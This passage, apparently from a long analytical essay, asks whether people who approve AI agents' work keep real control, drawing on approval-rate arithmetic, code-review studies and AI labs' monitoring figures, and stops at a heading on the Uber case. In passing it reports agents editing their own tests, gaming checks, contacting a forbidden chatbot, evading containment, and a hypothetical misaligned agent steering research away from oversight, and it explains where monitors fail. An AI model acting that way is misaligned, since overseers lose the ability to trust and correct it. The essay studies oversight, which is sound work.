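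These numbers should be read with caution. Anthropic ran the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. The design also combines rarity, fatigue and haste, so it can't show how much each contributed. An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Even so, the artificial setting alone can't explain a catch rate as low as 13.6 percent.

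Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: beginners have little need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

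This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of watchfulness than they seem. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90 percent of turns. Supplying missing technical context or corrections made up 32 percent of the reasons for interrupting, and the agent being slow, unresponsive or doing too much made up 17 percent. The study does not report how many faults either group missed. It most clearly suggests that a user who no longer approves anything may still be supervising, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight.

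### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate of 97 percent sounds like rubber-stamping, but a perfect approver would have the same rate if 3 percent of the prompts deserved refusal. The rate depends on three quantities: the share *p* of proposals that are faulty, the approver's catch rate *c*, and the share *f* of sound proposals that the approver refuses by mistake. The approval rate is then

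1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

Very different approvers can arrive at the same number. Here are three, each with 1,000 proposals:

| Approver | Faulty proposals | Faulty proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches one fault in ten | 300 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |

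The third approver refuses as often as the first, but the refusals have nothing to do with the proposals. To tell the three approvers apart, an employer has to know how many proposals were faulty, which seeded errors can reveal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe how far an agent acts alone. Under this scheme, a bank's claim about an agent's level of autonomy fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". To show this, the logs would need to record not only yes or no but at least the time each decision took and any changes the approver made.

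Results can improve even when the catch rate falls. Suppose an approver who never refuses a sound proposal receives 1,000 proposals, of which 10 percent are faulty, and catches 60 percent of the faulty ones. The company then buys a better agent, and only 1 percent of its proposals are faulty. The approver now seldom finds a fault, trusts the agent more, and catches only 20 percent of the faulty proposals. The number of faulty proposals approved per 1,000 still falls from 40 to 8.

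| | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 100 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 60 | 2 |
| Faults missed | 40 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 99.8% |

The approver now removes two faults, down from 60. But only 8 faults now get through, down from 40, so the company will think that oversight has improved if it judges oversight by results. At ten minutes a proposal, 1,000 reviews take 167 hours in both cases. Each fault caught used to take less than three hours of review, and now takes 83.

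The company did not necessarily choose badly. If the approver had stayed as careful as before, four of the better agent's faults would have got through instead of eight, and the company may not think catching the other four is worth the effort. This assumes that the remaining faults cost about as much as the old ones. If the eight that get through are like the missing refund limit, and each costs more than five times as much as a typical old fault, the company loses more than it did before.

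The numbers look worse for control than for results. If a defect in the next version of the agent makes 10 percent of its proposals faulty again, an approver who still catches 20 percent of the faults will miss 80, twice as many as at the start. As long as the approver's habits stay the same, the quality of the accepted work depends almost entirely on the quality of the agent.

### Developers who review agents' code

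For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues drew the shortcuts of trusting the agent's plan and trusting the tests from this study. The developers described two more shortcuts. They skimmed summaries, lists of changed functions or diagrams they had asked the agent to draw, and relied on this to tell whether anything was wrong. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about.

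One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and said the lines "looked legit". Someone who cannot yet tell good Go from bad can spend an hour reading the code and be no more likely to reject it. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is a useful check if the agents make different mistakes, but agents trained on similar code may well miss the same errors.

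Refusing a proposal also creates new work. An agent may change other parts of the code while fixing a fault, so the developers felt they had to review everything again. This gives an approver who has found one fault some reason to hope there isn't a second.

One developer who took no shortcuts said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This developer worked on part of a larger system and had to explain the code in meetings where colleagues decided how to connect it to theirs. Developers were generally stricter with code for large existing systems than with prototypes. This counts against premise 4 as a general claim, since it shows that people can review carefully when they expect questions about the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They may be right about the developers' motives, but a reviewer who takes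 a sensible shortcut can still miss the refund limit.

Interviews show what people say they do, and 12 of these 17 people worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. A useful complement is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which used company-wide records to follow 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and they did so in ten months.

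By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Reviewers still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

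The number of reviews with comments hardly changed while the workload doubled, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra work by approving quickly, although an approval without comments may also follow a careful reading that found nothing to criticise. Reviewers paid no less attention to the agents' work than to other work. Pull requests that the company attributed to AI drew about 9 percent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging.

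He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were letting more faults through. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human review may have caught few faults, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. The damage also may not have appeared yet. A missing refund limit would not affect these figures until somebody noticed the losses, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study therefore supports the claim that review becomes thinner under pressure to produce, but it does not show that the company's software became worse.

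### Seconds per decision

Two disputed cases outside software are often cited as proof that human approval is a formality. Both rely on figures for how many seconds people took to approve each decision.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off refusals of claims in batches. The refusals came from a program called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

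Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program was a simple sorting tool without artificial intelligence, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna thus defended the program's rule more than the doctors' review. A doctor's signature adds nothing to a claim that can be settled by comparing two codes, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a claim that needs medical judgment. The average does not show how long any doctor spent on a particular claim, but it rules out a careful reading of most of them.

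The second case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on it, citing six anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said it had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

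The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law. The central disagreement between the two accounts is whether anyone investigated a name before the 20 seconds began, and neither anonymous testimony nor a statement of the rules can settle it.

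If the officers' account is right, what the check covers matters more than how long it takes. About 100 of 1,000 marked people would have been marked wrongly, and the check could have removed only the women among them. An officer who spent a minute confirming that the target was a man would have caught no more errors. If the army's account is right, 20 seconds might be enough for a last look after a thorough investigation. A short approval time is more suspicious when the approver has to do all the checking within it, as the engineer did with the refund code, than when others have already checked the work properly.

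### When checking is easier than doing

The case for premise 4 so far rests on work that is hard to check, but some work is much easier to check than to do. Confirming that 83 and 97 multiply to 8,051 takes a few seconds, while finding those factors takes longer. Someone who could never have found them can still judge the answer without taking part in the work or trusting whoever supplied it. If approving an agent's proposal were always like this, premise 4 would be false.

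A machine-checked proof can leave a person much less to review before approving an agent's work. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and give it to a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. If an agent submits a 5,000-line proof with one invalid step, the program rejects it, however convincing the agent's explanation sounds. Nobody has to read the 5,000 lines, so fatigue, trust in the agent and the rarity of errors don't affect whether the invalid step is caught. The mathematician still has to read the theorem and its definitions, since the agent may have proved a slightly different statement, and confirm that the agent didn't add an assumption. That material may fit on a page, but only someone who knows the subject can judge it.

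Tests give a weaker guarantee, because they run a program on particular inputs and can reveal faults but cannot exclude those that appear only with other inputs. *Building to the Test* (2026) examined how agents work towards tests by asking them to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, a set of components for other programs to use. A suite of 222 tests checked the behaviour through a demonstration program that used the library. Agents learned the names of the tests they had failed but never saw the tests. Passing the tests did not establish that the library was reusable, and the researchers audited it separately. They summarise their finding in the subtitle, "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested".

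One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues proposed that people review the tests and take full responsibility for them, after which nobody would need to look at the code. This would save most of the reading, but it is hard to write tests that capture everything the company wants, including the refund limit. The company must also prevent the agent from changing the tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that coding agents may modify their own tests.

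There is no similar shortcut for checking strategic advice. Suppose the retailer's directors ask an agent whether to leave a foreign market, and it recommends leaving. They can check the sales figures and the arithmetic. But the recommendation also depends on forecasts and on how much weight the agent gave to the company's reputation, and the agent may not have considered alternatives such as selling only online. The directors cannot test whether the recommendation is right. If they follow it, they will wait a few years to see the consequences, without ever learning what would have happened if they had stayed. To judge the advice independently, they would have to repeat much of the analysis. Even then, the agent can influence them, as agents arguing for a method chosen by coin toss influenced most of the analysts they worked with.

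Approvers appear to tend to rely on an agent most when its errors are hardest to detect. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that an AI system's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking its output is easier than solving the task alone. In medicine, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify.

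Premise 4 needs a restriction. People can judge a proposal independently at the moment of approval if they have a check that a faulty proposal would fail, and the time and knowledge to use it. The premise is well supported where they can only read the agent's work and see whether it looks right, especially when they have a long queue and the agent is seldom wrong. Both situations can occur in a single proposal. The engineer could confirm in a minute that the new refund code rejects an excessive refund, but no test can show whether the new structure of the 60 files will make the code easier or harder to change in two years.

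## Control through goals, limits and the power to stop

According to premise 5, an approver has no means of control apart from the approval itself. The obvious objection is that we say leaders control their organisations even though they approve work that others did. A minister signs a bill that officials drafted, a chief executive approves a factory that engineers designed, and a commander authorises a plan that a staff wrote. Few of them could redo the work. If taking little part in the work ruled out control, hardly anyone in charge of a large organisation would have any.

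Some people who only approve the work of AI agents may have no meaningful control over it. A minister who signs whatever officials put forward similarly has formal authority but no real authority. But other ministers get their way without reading every draft, because they can rely on more than their own reading.

### What stands behind a manager's approval

At least six things help a manager who approves the work of human subordinates. Some of them also help a person who approves the work of an AI agent.

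| Support | How it works among people | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Subordinates know the customs of the job and notice when an instruction would have an absurd result | In part: the agent follows many conventions but may break one that no colleague would |
| Questions | The manager can ask why, and compare the answer with what others say | In part: the agent answers at any hour, but its answers also need checking |
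| Sanctions | Fear of dismissal or disgrace makes people careful even when nobody looks | Hardly: the agent has no career or reputation to protect |
| Rival advisers | A finance department has its own reasons to find fault with another department's plan | Only if the rival agents make different mistakes |
| Slow pace | A plan takes months, so objections have time to surface | Only if the employer makes the agent wait |
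| Later audit | Subordinates expect someone to examine the records | Yes, often with fuller records, if someone has time to read them |

Shared training matters most for things that nobody writes down. A human programmer tidying the refund code would probably have asked before removing a limit on payments. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet, who works on AI at the World Economic Forum, describes two agents that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, where they handled prices, stock, suppliers and hiring. The café's agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet argues that a human employee brings judgement, caution and something to lose. An agent has none of these by default, so the organisation has to supply them from outside. Two shops are too few for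 a comparison with human managers, who also order the wrong things, but ordering supplies that don't fit one's own menu would be an odd mistake for a person.

Sanctions are the hardest support to replace because they affect work that the manager never sees. An official who fears for their job checks the figures before the minister asks. An employer can stop using an agent, and its developer can retrain it, but somebody has to find the fault first. The employer can also cancel the developer's contract, which gives the developer's staff a reason to be careful, though they did not make the decision about the refund limit.

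Managers also learn whom to trust. After ten years, a minister knows which official exaggerates and which one leaves out bad news. An approver can learn similar things about an agent, but a new version may make that knowledge out of date within months.

The objection defeats a simple version of the argument, in which control requires taking part in the work. But several of the supports a minister relies on are weaker or missing for someone who approves an agent's work, so that person's employer has to make up for them in other ways.

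### Goals and limits

A goal applies to the whole task, including the parts nobody will review. The engineer at the retailer could have asked the agent to rewrite the refund code so that every customer gets the same refund as before. That instruction would have ruled out dropping the limit, even though it doesn't mention the limit. To write it, the engineer needs to know what the company cares about and which of those things the agent won't assume unless told, but doesn't need to know the 60 files.

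Goals usually fail because they are incomplete. Duet says that the agent in San Francisco made consistent but economically flawed pricing decisions, and she partly blames loosely defined objectives for both agents' failures. Some goals are also hard to state in a form that an agent can work towards. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* gives the example of "a pretty website", which is too difficult to measure for the agent to optimise directly. Better wording also gives the engineer no more control if the agent would have dropped the limit under either instruction.

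Limits on access and spending hold even if the agent misunderstood the goal. Suppose the retailer's payment system stops paying refunds once they reach 20,000 euros in a day, and the agent cannot change that setting. A fault in the refund code can cost at most that much a day, whatever the engineer overlooked. The total loss stays near 20,000 euros if an accountant checks the refunds every morning, but it can reach 60,000 if nobody checks from Friday to Monday.

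A person setting such a limit has to know how harm could occur and how much of it the company can bear, but doesn't have to understand the agent's proposal. Duet recommends that organisations keep a single record of an agent's powers, listing the permitted actions, the situations and conditions in which they are allowed, and the people who oversee them. The same agent can have wide powers in one workflow and narrow ones in another, and the organisation can extend or withdraw them as it learns how the agent behaves. This seems sensible, though Duet offers no evidence yet of how well such records work.

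Limits can fail because they are too crude, as when the cap on refunds blocks honest customers' refunds on a busy day after Christmas. An agent can also do harm with access it needs for its task. The retailer's agent, for example, was authorized to edit the refund code. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents with strong hacking abilities have already got around restrictions meant to contain them.

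### Reserved decisions, stopping and audit

Nobody can approve every step of a task that has thousands of them. An organisation can instead require a human decision at defined points. It chooses these points by how much harm an action could do, how hard it would be to undo and how sensitive the matter is. For example, an agent could rename a variable on its own but would need a person's consent to delete a customer database. This leaves the person with fewer requests and more time for each. The organisation may start with many such points and drop some as the agent proves reliable.

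This arrangement requires someone to foresee which decisions will matter. It fails when an important decision looks routine, as the removal of the refund limit did in a tidier version of the code. It also fails when earlier steps have already settled the matter. A director may have the final say on whether to move to a new warehouse system, but if the agent has spent a month converting the stock records, refusing would waste much of that work. The person must also be able to judge the decision, so all the difficulties of approval still apply, though to fewer decisions. If the organisation drops a checkpoint because the agent has done well, it needs to reconsider that choice when a new version of the agent comes out.

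The power to stop or reverse an action is useful only to someone who knows in time that something is wrong, what to restore, and what the stop itself will break. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to contact. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. The delay came from the time people took to understand what was happening and act on it.

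Even a fast stop can leave damage behind. The retailer can restore its old refund code in minutes, but it may never recover the money it has paid out. A company that wants to rely on stopping therefore has to arrange the work so that its effects are gradual or small. For example, it could apply the new refund code to one customer in a hundred for the first week. The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation.

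People can also fail to stop an agent when too many flags arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that normally reviews about 50 a week. At its normal rate, the team would need 100 weeks to review them all. It would presumably work faster in an emergency, but it would have to work a hundred times faster to finish within a week.

Auditing afterwards cannot undo a loss, but it can prevent the next one. The auditor needs records of what the agent did and a standard for what it should have done. The retailer's auditor, for example, could compare a month of payments with the company's refund policy without reading any code. An audit fails if nobody recorded the relevant facts or if the auditor does not know the policy. It can also fail without anyone noticing, as the builder of a healthcare system found out.

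### An operator who could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a woman without formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform that helped staff at a healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll. She could not have built it alone and could not realistically have supervised the agents by reading their code. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

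She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan before it began. After the agent finished, project tests ran, and a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation reviewed the change. She then tried the change herself on a private copy of the platform. Nothing entered production, the live system the practice used, without her explicit approval. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents from accessing real production data throughout.

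The main coding agent started each session afresh, so it first read a rulebook and lists of unfinished work. Agents could propose new lessons for later sessions, but only she could make them permanent. A bad lesson could affect everything the agent built afterwards, not just one page. For difficult decisions, she sent the same brief to models from several companies without showing them each other's answers, much as a minister might consult rival advisers.

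This worked well for things she could see. She could open a page and find out whether it did what she wanted. She had no such view of the backups or the audits, and depended there on evidence that other software produced. That evidence misled her several times:

- Some monitors confirmed that certain steps of a backup had taken place, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running and reported no failure.
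- Another report worked out its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 80 return a result and 76 of those pass, such a report shows 95 percent, although only 76 percent of the checks have passed.
- One monitor mistook legitimate work that took a long time for a failure, and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair that disrupted the practice's operations.

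The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. The researchers later compared her checks with published security standards that nobody had consulted when writing the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82 percent). The standards are public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and good coverage does not prove that the platform was secure.

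She needed to know what each check had detected, what could be concluded from its result and what would happen as a consequence, which is different from what a programmer needs to know. For instance, a message that a backup step has run is much weaker evidence that the data can be recovered than a successful attempt to restore it. A person can learn this distinction without learning to program, but somebody has to know which questions to ask.

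One case cannot show that the operator's methods produced fewer faults than another arrangement would have. She also helped create the platform and the way of supervising it, so her account may be too favourable. But one case is enough to provide a counterexample to premise 5. She took little part in writing the code, yet she still decided the agents' goals, what they could access, what they would remember and what they could release.

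### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI are a harder case. Their staff are experts, but the work is changing quickly, and their agents help to build later agents, so an unnoticed fault may carry over into the next system.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic uses to measure this change. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale, which has six levels, from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, "AI collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "AI leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

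At AL4, the person's role is close to that of an approver. The person makes a request at the beginning and approves the outcome at the end, and the agent makes most of the decisions in between. The person can also correct the agent along the way, so they have a little more control than someone who can only accept or refuse.

In August 2026, the latest month for which Anthropic has reported figures, people closely directing an AI system (AL3) was still far more common in its research and development than people mostly approving the system's work (AL4). AL4 accounted for 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5, so at least 64 percent was at AL3.

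AI systems also produced these figures. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research and development activities. Another investigated how the staff and their AI systems had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution on the six-level scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If the rating agent tends to give AI too much credit, the 26 percent figure is too high, but a constant bias would not easily explain the rise since February.

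Even below AL5, setting goals can be almost the only role left to people. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* as saying that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". They define direction-setting as deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Since the agents designed the experiments, people may have done little more than choose the questions.

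METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its assessment in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the acceleration came from AI, mainly from researchers who used it as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

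This fits the figures from August, when most of the work was at AL3. But METR measured how fast the models improved, not whether the people in charge would have noticed a bad decision. Outsiders also can't check much of the assessment. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to protect confidential information, and that METR warned readers they would have to trust its judgement more than usual. METR also noted that the underlying index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

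The faster pace removes one of the supports that managers have. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work, because the agents write code faster than people can examine it. Pistillo and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. That time looks like waste to a company racing its competitors, but it gives people their chance to object. As agents get faster, the company gives up more work for each hour they wait.

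### How much agent activity people see

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside the leading companies. The estimate covers two companies, and their numbers differ widely.

They report that OpenAI's own publication implies that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding runs went on to human review, but they don't show how they got this range. They do show their calculation for Anthropic. Its monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's activity) a week, which is one or two in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore be 50 to 100 million transcripts, and people review about 50 of them.

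| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate counts | Internal coding runs escalated for review | Flagged transcripts that people review |
| Share | 0.001 to 0.01% | 0.00005 to 0.0001% |
| In other words | One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | One in two million to one in a million |

OpenAI's share is 10 to 200 times as large as Anthropic's, but this need not mean that OpenAI is more careful. One long coding run may count as a single item at one company and as several transcripts at the other. OpenAI published its account in March 2026, while Anthropic's figures cover August and only its most-used internal platform. Since nobody has measured both companies in the same way, the estimates suggest that people in these safety teams see very little, but they support hardly any comparison between the two companies.

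People see more of the agents' work than the estimates suggest, because the estimates leave out engineers who read an agent's code before they merge it and researchers who supervise their own agents. Automated systems check much more. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action on Anthropic's main platform before it takes effect. In August that monitor examined over a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000.

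People may still have control when they review only a small share of the work. A bank investigates a tiny part of its payments and can still catch most fraud if it chooses the right ones. The difficulty at the laboratories is that AI systems make most of the choices about what people review.

### When AI systems select and summarise

At Anthropic, further automated review narrows the 100,000 flagged transcripts to about 50 for people to review, or one in 2,000. AI systems also summarise these transcripts for the reviewers. A person therefore learns of a dangerous action only if a monitor flags it, the next stage ranks it highly and the summary includes what made it dangerous. If each step independently succeeded 90 percent of the time, people would learn of about 73 percent of dangerous actions. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the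 human reviews that follow them, so the real success rates are unknown.

The steps may also fail together. In *Agentic Artifact Creation*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 systems in which AI builds or revises a product, and 29 benchmarks. They warn that AI judges may add little independent evidence if they share the preferences or blind spots of the system they judge. In the healthcare case, the agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have missed the same faults.

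People could read a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor has flagged. If one in a thousand of these transcripts contained a certain fault, there would be 50,000 to 100,000 cases a week at Anthropic, but a team that read 50 transcripts a week would need 20 weeks on average to find one. A sample that small can reveal a common problem in time, but it has almost no chance of finding a rare and serious one.

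Managers also rely on other people to select and summarize what they read. A minister reads a two-page note on a 300-page report, and someone else decided which reports deserved a note. The minister can tolerate this because journalists, courts and political opponents look for what the note left out and have their own reasons to publish it. But nobody outside an AI laboratory has comparable access to its agents' transcripts.

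So people can keep a weaker form of control when AI does the reviewing. They no longer decide individual cases, but they decide what the monitors look for, what happens when a monitor raises an alarm, and which original records remain open to inspection. This control over policy satisfies the tracking condition if the treatment of cases would change when people's reasons changed. But people can correct the policy only if they sometimes learn what the monitors missed. An engineer who sees only a summary, and cannot open the transcript behind it, is again relying on the agent's own account.

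### When agents propose the goals

Pistillo and colleagues expect agents to take over part of setting goals as well, which seemed the safest means of control because people know their own aims better than an agent does. They cite reports that agents are getting better at proposing experiments and at judging which research is worth doing. If an agent proposes a goal and a person accepts it, setting the goal becomes another approval. The person then has to judge the proposed goal independently, with all the difficulties of judging finished work.

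Goals can be harder to judge than code. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could steer a company towards kinds of AI that are harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. Either could look like an ordinary research plan. No test will show that a company is investigating the wrong question, and years may pass before anyone suspects it.

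Human advisers have always proposed goals, and the people they serve sometimes refuse them. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes that its next task be to halve the time staff spend on refunds. The owner may know that the shop keeps its customers because staff take time over complaints. The owner can reject the proposal for that reason, which does not come from the agent, without understanding the software. But when judging the goal itself takes expert knowledge, as with choosing which line of research will produce the safest system, the person may have no view of their own to compare with the agent's.

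Other means of control still work when people cannot judge a goal well. A laboratory can let agents propose experiments but have people allocate the computing power, so that no large experiment starts without someone's consent. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion, since that determines what an agent could do with a goal of its own. They also want companies to publish a list of the decisions reserved for people. Such a list might include large training runs, the release of a system and any reduction in oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which.

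Somebody must hold all these powers, but often it is not the approver. The operator of the healthcare platform held nearly all of them, so premise 5 is false in her case. The engineer at the retailer could at least have written a better instruction, but someone else may have chosen the agent's permissions, set the daily cap on refunds and decided who can halt payments. Those people may keep the company in control of its refunds. Premise 5 is true of the engineer if someone else also wrote the instruction and the engineer cannot change the limits or stop the agent.

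## Who is responsible for an approved decision, and what the law requires

The engineer's name is on the retailer's record of the merge, but approving the merge gave the engineer little control over the refund code. People may make the mistake of concluding that nobody is responsible for the lost money, or of blaming the engineer for a loss the engineer could hardly have prevented.

### Responsibility gaps

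People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they assume the maker or operator controls it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this assumption fails for machines that learn, because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

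Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar result for autonomous weapons by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. Suppose a weapon decides for itself to attack soldiers who are surrendering. Its designers did not make that decision. The officer who sent it out would have to answer for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). The weapon cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

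Sparrow's argument covers few machines. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) points out that it concerns robots that choose their own ends and can reject their programmed rules. A coding agent needs neither ability to delete a refund limit while tidying up code. Matthias's argument requires only that a machine be unpredictable, and coding agents are. But people can be responsible for harm that they foresaw only in general. The owner of a dog that bites cannot predict whom it will bite next, but is still responsible for letting it loose. An employer who knows that agents sometimes delete business rules is in much the same position, even if nobody could have predicted this particular deletion.

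Schulzke answers Sparrow differently in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, by looking for responsibility in the whole chain of command instead of testing each candidate alone. A company also has such a chain, which at the retailer includes the engineer, the manager who set the weekly target and whoever bought the agent.

There can also be a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in another. Someone is culpable if they deserve blame, and accountable if they owe an explanation to the people affected or to the public. They may also have a duty to prevent future harm. The engineer may deserve little blame for the missing limit but still owe colleagues an honest account of the ten-minute review. Whoever was to blame for the loss, the retailer needs someone with a duty to prevent another.

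### The moral crumple zone

After a public accident, people seldom leave responsibility unassigned for long. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls an operator who is blamed despite having only limited control over what went wrong a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

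One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

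Her other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, shows how an official rule can determine in advance who is blamed. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that can have failed. An approval requirement can work the same way. If a coding agent has done everything expected of it once it asks for consent, any fault that gets through is by definition the approver's.

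Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had entered commands in a way that triggered a software error, and the machine then indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones are most likely right after a well-publicised accident, and where the operator could see that something was wrong.

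The missing refund limit partly resembles both kinds of case. The losses would emerge slowly, as the overdoses did, so the retailer would have time for a proper investigation. But the omission was visible in the code, and anyone who opens the right file afterwards will wonder how the engineer overlooked it.

Elish draws on a handful of accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, and writes about perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Her cases show that operators can become crumple zones but not how often they do. Calling an operator a crumple zone also means judging how much control they had, and people may disagree about that, as they do about the Uber crash.

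### The prosecution of the Uber operator

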